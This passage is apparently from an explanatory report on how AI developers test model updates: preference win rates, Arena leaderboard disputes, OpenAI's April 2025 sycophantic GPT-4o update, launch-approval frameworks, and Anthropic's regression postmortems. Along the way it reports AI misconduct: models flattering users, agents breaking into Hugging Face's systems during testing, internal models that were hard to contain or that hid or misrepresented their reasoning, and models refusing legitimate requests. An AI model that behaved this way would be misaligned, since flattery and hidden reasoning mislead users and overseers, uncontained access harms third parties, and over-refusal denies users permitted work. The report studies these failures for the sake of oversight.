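The formula also predicts results between models that have not been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe each model's strength. Real preferences may not fit that assumption, for example if C is unusually good at programming and programmers cast most of the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the method also assumes that the comparisons are an unbiased sample and that a chain of comparisons connects every pair of models.

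A new version can have a high win rate and still contain a regression. Suppose 80% of users prefer the new version 65% of the time, and the other 20% prefer it only 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 60%, even though a fifth of users mostly prefer the old version. A win rate also counts a win for slightly better wording the same as a win for correcting a medical error.

### Preference results published at launches

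Developers sometimes publish win rates when they release a model. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), and the 2026 announcements of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| New model | Compared with | Win rate of the new model | Who judged, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-4o | 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% | Human testers, on three classes of query |
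| GPT-5 pro (August 2025) | GPT-5 thinking | 67.8% | Outside experts, on over 1,000 economically valuable reasoning prompts |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | The Grok model then in use | 64.78% | Blind comparisons on live traffic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 70% | Users in early testing of Claude Code |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% | Users in early testing of Claude Code |
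| GPT-5.4 (2026) | GPT-5.2 | 68.0% | Human raters, on prompts asking for presentations |

These percentages can't be compared with one another because the judges, prompts and opponents differ. GPT-5 pro's opponent was a version of GPT-5 with less reasoning time, not an older model. The GPT-5.4 result covers only presentations, and raters preferred that model's presentations partly for their appearance and variety.

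The Grok result is the closest to a full test on production traffic. Between 1 and 14 November, xAI gave preliminary builds to a growing share of users without announcing it, and ran comparisons throughout. It published one figure for the whole period and no sample size. Because xAI tested more than one build, the figure may not apply exactly to the model it released.

If each prompt received one judgement, the margin of error for GPT-5 pro, based on the number of prompts, is roughly three points either way. OpenAI also reported that the model made 22% fewer major errors than GPT-5 thinking, which is useful because an expert can prefer an answer for its style even when it contains a mistake.

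In explaining their choices, Anthropic's early testers said Sonnet 4.6 was less prone to over-engineering than Opus 4.5 and less likely to claim success falsely. But users still preferred Sonnet 4.5 in about 30% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6. The overall percentage doesn't show whether these were mostly close calls, which would be no cause for concern, or came mainly from one kind of programming, which would point to a regression.

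Companies also choose when to publish such results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives many benchmark scores and customer quotations but no win rate. Published win rates are therefore a poor guide to how often new models lose preference tests.

### What distorts preference data

People may choose longer or more heavily formatted answers even when these are no more useful. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators analysed how length, headings, lists and bold text affected votes, and found that length mattered most. They now correct for these features by adding terms for them to the rating formula, a method they call "style control".

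Suppose a candidate wins 58% of comparisons and tends to give longer answers. If the extra length alone would give an equally good model a 56% win rate, the corrected win rate is about 52%. The correction can go too far, because some long answers win by including something the user needed, and the formula cannot fully separate that benefit from a preference for length.

Flattery is a more serious problem because users may reward an answer that harms them. The April 2025 GPT-4o update won its A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it and then concluded that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training the update. A model trained to earn approval is likely to do well on a test that measures approval, so the test provides less independent evidence.

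OpenAI has since added separate tests with prompts designed to draw out sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). The share of sycophantic replies on these tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI says that reducing sycophancy sometimes reduces user satisfaction. An improvement can therefore look like a regression in an A/B test, so the developer has to decide in advance which measure takes priority.

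Commercial pressure makes it harder to choose between versions. After GPT-5's release, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a message saying the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

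Those complaints may partly reflect attachment to a familiar product. People may also use a new version more at first because it is new, then lose interest. Either effect can distort the results of a short test. A developer can check for them by running the test longer and plotting the difference between the groups by days since each user switched. It can also look separately at new customers, who never used the old version. The single percentage that xAI published for its two-week rollout does not show whether the preference for Grok 4.1 was growing or fading.

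Ratings also come from an unrepresentative minority of users. Anthropic describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected", and says it skews towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. A change in who leaves ratings can look like a change in quality. Suppose a model gives a million replies, of which 50,000 are bad. Users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the bad replies and a thumbs-up to 1% of the good ones, so 1,000 of the 10,500 ratings, or 9.5%, are negative. If a friendlier version doubles the thumbs-up rate, the negative share falls to 5%, although the model gives as many bad replies as before.

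Dividing thumbs-down by all replies instead of all ratings would fix the problem in this example, but it would not help if a charming tone stopped people from reporting mistakes. Developers would then need evidence that users do not have to volunteer, such as whether a task succeeded, or trained raters' reviews of randomly chosen conversations. Anthropic recommends such reviews for subjective questions.

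### Private testing on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gives developers some of the benefits of a live test without experimenting on their own customers. Developers can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label and receive its results privately. xAI lists the code names "quasarflux" and "tensor" for the two Grok 4.1 modes that topped the leaderboard when Grok 4.1 launched.

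Singh and colleagues examined about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they rejected. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Choosing the best of several scores tends to inflate the result, even if the variants are equally good, because the highest score probably benefited from luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

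LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise.

A more substantial disagreement is over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the testing of 20 variants and found that the best score rose by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from ten variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's objections, argues that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that it mixed luck with real differences between variants. LMArena puts the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000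 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure for the effect of luck alone. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average. After 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

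LMArena sees no problem with those real differences, since it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In an earlier statement quoted by The Decoder, its team called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That argument works only if Arena's voters want the same things as a product's users and the developer releases the model it tested.

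Meta's Llama 4 entry failed the second condition. In a statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. LMArena then added the public version separately and changed its rules.

Some evidence also suggests that developers can tune a model to this kind of test without improving it much elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

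The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit many variants. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that private testing is open to any developer. It also says that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

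Arena has since adopted rules to address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, the score of a model tested before release stays preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. A developer that gets early access to the leaderboard must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. Developers can still test several private variants and withdraw the ones that do badly, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, suggesting three at a time.

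## Who decides on a launch, and how much do expert impressions count?

By the end of testing, a developer has offline scores, A/B results and impressions from staff who have used the candidate model. When these disagree, someone has to decide what to do. The best-documented example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released despite some testers' misgivings.

### What a vibe check can catch

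Experienced model designers carry out OpenAI's vibe checks. They have absorbed the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and they spend significant time with each new model, judging whether its replies feel helpful and respectful and fit those principles. OpenAI acknowledges that this is partly a matter of taste. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, runs the check for that chatbot.

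An offline evaluation measures only the qualities that someone thought to score. A tester can notice a fault that nobody had listed, such as praise that seems fine in one reply and tiresome after ten. An A/B test can also pick up unlisted faults, but only if they make users click less or return less often, and flattery can make users click or return more.

Vibe checks use small samples, which limits what they can find. If ten testers have 50 conversations each, a fault that affects 5% of conversations will appear about 25 times, but the testers have only about a 5% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000. Small losses of ability are also hard to notice. If a model's success rate on a task falls from 90% to 85%, a tester who tries the task 20 times should expect 17 successes instead of 18.

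Testers may also differ from the users at greatest risk. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Staff who talk to a model as themselves are unlikely to have similar conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had tested many small changes to GPT-4o's training separately and then combined them. The candidate that staff called HH won the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

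The Model Behavior team then said HH felt off. One member said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate, since staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Times article does not say whether the Slack discussion reached the people who made the decision. OpenAI overruled a specific warning if the testers named sycophancy, but if they reported only a vague unease, the company lacked a way to turn it into a test.

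OpenAI says it had to choose between launching the update and withholding it on subjective grounds alone, despite good offline and A/B results. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account says who gave final approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

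The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy and kept GG because going back further would have caused a capability regression, losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why the checks passed it

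The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes together, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

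Adding a useful signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the main reward signal and gains 2 points on user feedback. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and feedback has 20%, the reply scores −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages flattery. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the same reply scores −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training encourages it.

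Small effects can also add up. If reviewers accept a rise of up to three points in flattering replies, three changes that each add two points will pass separately, but together they add six points and should fail. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten optional changes can produce 1,024 models. OpenAI sensibly tested the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

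That gap is hard to excuse because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

But a test might not have settled the matter. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should have had tests for sycophancy, but asked what they would have shown. A rule that a candidate must be no more sycophantic than the current version would have compared it with GG, which was itself too flattering. A test of single replies might also have missed part of the problem. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use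 of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

Before this launch, the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block releases. After the rollback, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, and to block launches over qualitative signals even when A/B test results looked good. Some updates would have an "alpha" phase, in which users could opt in to try the model and give feedback before release.

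Because the promise includes reliability, it covers some capability regressions as well as faults in a model's manner. But OpenAI did not say how much reliability a model may lose or how many testers must object.

There is some evidence that OpenAI kept part of the promise in later launches. It added sycophancy tests and reported much better results for GPT-5. The non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues, although it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default even though it was less validating, and some users disliked the change. This fits the promise to put behaviour ahead of popularity, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI knew before launch how users would react.

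The commercial pressure continued, and by November 2025 OpenAI was letting customers choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". It had reasonably argued in April that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. But each personality is also another version to test, and ChatGPT's goblin habit began when OpenAI trained one of them, then spread to the rest.

OpenAI has not publicly identified a launch that it stopped because of expert impressions alone. This is only weak evidence that it broke the promise, because the public usually doesn't hear about updates that never ship.

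### Safety sign-off and quality sign-off

The companies' published rules for approving a launch mostly concern severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The process has several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether the model has crossed a risk threshold or needs deeper study.
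3. If it has crossed one, staff describe the planned protections and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
4. The group recommends deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Company leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation.

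In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European Union law. It requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for further details of how OpenAI governs deployment decisions.

The April 2025 update probably fell outside this process, because OpenAI applies it to incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. The process would also be a poor way to find capability regressions, because its tests measure dangerous ability, and a candidate that had become worse at programming might appear safer.

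Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) also covers only catastrophic risks. Internal experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

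Anthropic's board and trust must both approve the report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

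Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every release. It publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. An ordinary update could therefore reach users without a new report, although the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions.

Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while other reviews cover the applications Google builds with those models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds rules for severe risks. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced those risks to an acceptable level. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk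 welcomes parts of the latest version but calls its governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Much less is public about who approves a model's ordinary quality. OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour at every launch but did not say who would do it. Anthropic's policy does not cover this. Google's forum may well consider quality along with risk, since it approves model releases in general. Users cannot tell from any of these arrangements who would have the authority to stop the launch of a model that was safe but worse at translation.

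### Disputes over release decisions in 2026

Most public disputes in 2026 were about models with too much dangerous ability. During testing in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios that the incident began a broader shift in how the companies thought about developing more powerful models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

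In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

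The people and rules behind OpenAI's decisions were also changing. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

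OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. For other people who do legitimate security work, this limit could have the same effect as a capability regression. Anthropic faced a related problem and updated its Fable and Mythos models after complaints, including that they refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which gave them a reason to satisfy customers as well as governments.

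Developers may use a model internally without releasing it to the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release the model, which it described to Axios as one of many exploratory versions (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

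By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies should release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

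OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few unhappy employees had these worries. But the sources chose to speak to a reporter, so their views do not show what share of staff agreed. They were also describing failures in internal tests, not just impressions, whereas in April 2025 the test results had looked good and only the testers had doubts.

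### Can anyone check the experts?

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that experienced testers can notice problems that other checks miss, but it is a single case, and it became public because the launch went badly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have objected to a harmless update, or whether they objected to GG before it shipped with a similar fault.

The rate of false alarms affects how much weight an objection deserves. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will object to four faulty ones and 19 sound ones, so an update they object to has a 17% chance of being seriously faulty. If a delay would allow staff to find and fix the fault, it is worthwhile when releasing a faulty update would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. For a product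 with hundreds of millions of users, a faulty update could easily do that much more harm than a short delay.

Before deciding whether to launch the update, OpenAI could also have asked the testers for examples of what felt off and turned them into a quick test. For instance, staff could have given HH and GG the same 200 weak business ideas and counted how often each model praised them. If the counts differed widely, the launch reviewers could have weighed that difference against the A/B results.

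Developers could make testers' impressions easier to check. Testers could compare the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and write down their concerns before discussing them with colleagues. After several launches, the company could compare those notes with what users reported to learn which testers gave useful warnings and which kinds of fault they tended to miss. Without such records, a company can't easily tell good judgement from a dislike of change, and it may lose the skill when an experienced tester leaves.

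Formal safety reviews depend on judgement too. OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on test scores and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out one threshold for AI research ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can dispute a written argument like this, which they can't do with an unrecorded impression.

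Expert impressions may become less reliable as models improve. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. A tester could have a pleasant conversation with such a model and notice nothing wrong. Vibe checks are better suited to finding faults that a model doesn't try to hide, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

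OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. The pilot includes discussions with employees and procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings. The assessors evaluate alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring, so a disagreement among staff over whether an update had made ChatGPT worse at everyday work would probably fall outside their remit.

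## Which regressions have slipped past developers' own tests?

Some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the April 2025 GPT-4o update before users received it. In two later incidents at Anthropic, testers did not notice most of the faults before release, and users noticed the effects first. Anthropic published postmortems on the two incidents in September 2025 and April 2026.

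### Three infrastructure bugs in August 2025

Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and wants users to get equally good answers from all of them. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude had become worse. At first, staff could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate, and it found three separate bugs.

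On 5 August, a routing bug began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was setting up for a one-million-token context window (the text a model can take into account at once). The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour of 31 August it affected 16% of requests. Customers of the cloud services were affected much less, with a peak of 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service.

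Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page updated during the investigation, mentions only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be accurate for the whole period, but about 30% of Claude Code users at the time had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a misrouted conversation were likely to go to the same server.

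Sticky routing concentrates the damage on fewer users. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, are misrouted. If this happens at random, about 330 users get at least one bad reply, and most of them get only one. If it instead happens to every message from the users affected, all 400 come from just eight users, who would find the product much worse than everyone else does.

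On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the next bug, a configuration error on its TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Someone writing in English might see a Thai word in the middle of an answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

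The remaining bug was in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, and it was the hardest to find. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The error also depended on things that should not have mattered, such as whether a debugging tool was on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the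 next.

Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. It reversed the change for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. The company then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

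### Why the evaluations did not show the damage

Before changing its infrastructure, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also do spot checks and release the change to a small "canary" group first. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a broken line of code, sees the error message and repairs it would get full marks on a test that grades the final result, even though the user waited longer and may have read some nonsensical output.

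Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's seemingly routine server change.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by restricting how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not examine many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. Users' descriptions could only partly make up for this, since users cannot know the batch size that produced a strange answer.

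Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve users, and tools for tracing complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (small automated checks that one piece of code gives the right output) and by Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is partly justified for the compiler bug. A unit test could compare the shortcut's answer with the exact one, which is a far more sensitive check than whether Claude still solves programming problems. But the bug depended on batch size and neighbouring operations, so engineers would have had to run that test in many configurations.

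### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 reached users for different reasons. Anthropic's tests did detect the downside of the first change, a lower default reasoning effort. The company made it on 4 March because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface appeared frozen.

Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower default. It announced the change inside the product and let people switch back, then made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The small average loss in its tests may also have hidden a larger loss on difficult work, but the company has not published a breakdown by difficulty.

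The caching bug, by contrast, got past every check. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches the conversation temporarily, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again with each message. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and resuming a long session then means reprocessing all of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens and uses up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

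On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

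The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests of the whole product, automated verification and use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, a condition that automated tests are unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also helped to hide it. One, on message queuing, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

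Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the staff already knew the code contained a bug. Anthropic has not reported how many false alarms the reviewer raises on correct code, which would determine whether engineers take its warnings seriously.

### Testing a system prompt line by line

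The third change was the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on 16 April, after testing it on the narrower set of evaluations.

While investigating the complaints, staff ran ablations, which measure what a component does by removing it. For a system prompt, the procedure is:

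1. Run a set of evaluations with the complete prompt.
2. Remove one line and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the same evaluations again on the same model.
4. Compare the scores, put the line back and repeat with the next line.

If the score rises when a line is removed, the line was probably lowering it. Ablations on a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

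InfoQ calls this a 3% drop in quality, which is too broad a description of a result from one evaluation. Anthropic has not named the evaluation, given its margin of error or said whether the drop was 3% or 3 percentage points. The same drop appeared on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The simplest explanation for why the broader set found the problem is that it included a kind of task that the instruction harmed and the narrower set lacked. More weeks of testing on the narrower set would have reduced the noise in its scores without adding that kind of task. For example, a word limit might not affect a quick fix but might hurt a long job in which the model uses the text between tool calls to plan. Anthropic has not confirmed which tasks suffered.

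The instruction may also have been harmless under the old prompt. Anthropic says it hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes. The invented scores here show how that could mislead a tester:

| System prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80 |
| Old prompt with the length limit | 80 |
| Old prompt with the other changes | 80 |
| Old prompt with the length limit and the other changes | 77 |

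Adding the length limit to the old prompt causes no loss, but removing it from the final prompt brings a gain of three points. Removing the other changes instead would bring the same gain, so the ablation shows that the limit contributes to the loss but not that it is the only cause. Ablation can also miss a problem when either of two lines is enough to cause the full loss, because removing only one changes nothing. Removing lines in pairs would reveal this, but a prompt with 50 lines has 1,225 pairs.

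InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and wrote a script to counteract five bad habits in the model. The user's results improved, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted all five habits at once, including a failure to reread source material, so the improvement can't show how much harm the length limit did.

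### What Anthropic promised to change

Besides running a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, Anthropic said that it would:

- continue the line-by-line ablations;
- restrict instructions written for a particular model to that model;
- add a soak period (a time in limited use before a full release), a broader suite and a gradual rollout for any change that could reduce intelligence;
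- have more staff use the exact public build of Claude Code;
- give its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code.

The broad suite would probably have caught the length limit, because Anthropic already had an evaluation that showed the drop. The caching bug would have been harder to catch. Soak periods and gradual rollouts apply to changes that could reduce intelligence, and engineers might not have put the caching change in that category because they intended it only to save time and money. Having more staff use the public build might not have caught the bug either, since it did not appear in most command-line sessions.

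Anthropic's September 2025 promises mostly concerned the systems that run its models. In 2026, the company could immediately confirm that those systems were working, which may mean the earlier improvements had helped. The new faults were in the part of Claude Code that decides what text and settings to send to the model.

Users supplied some of the evidence about that layer. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not verify everything in her report, but the symptoms she described fit the faults Anthropic found. Measuring how the model works, as she did, can reveal a change even when the model still completes most tasks. Anthropic combines evaluations of Claude Code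 with production monitoring, but it has not said whether it tracks such behaviour.

User reports can also come late. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a bad reply when they are talking to Claude Code, but a failure in an automated process may stay hidden until several tasks later. The commenter was worried about Claude Code handing work to Haiku, a cheaper model. Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss that problem, but any of the faults it does discuss could stay hidden in the same way.

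### How an average dilutes a local fault

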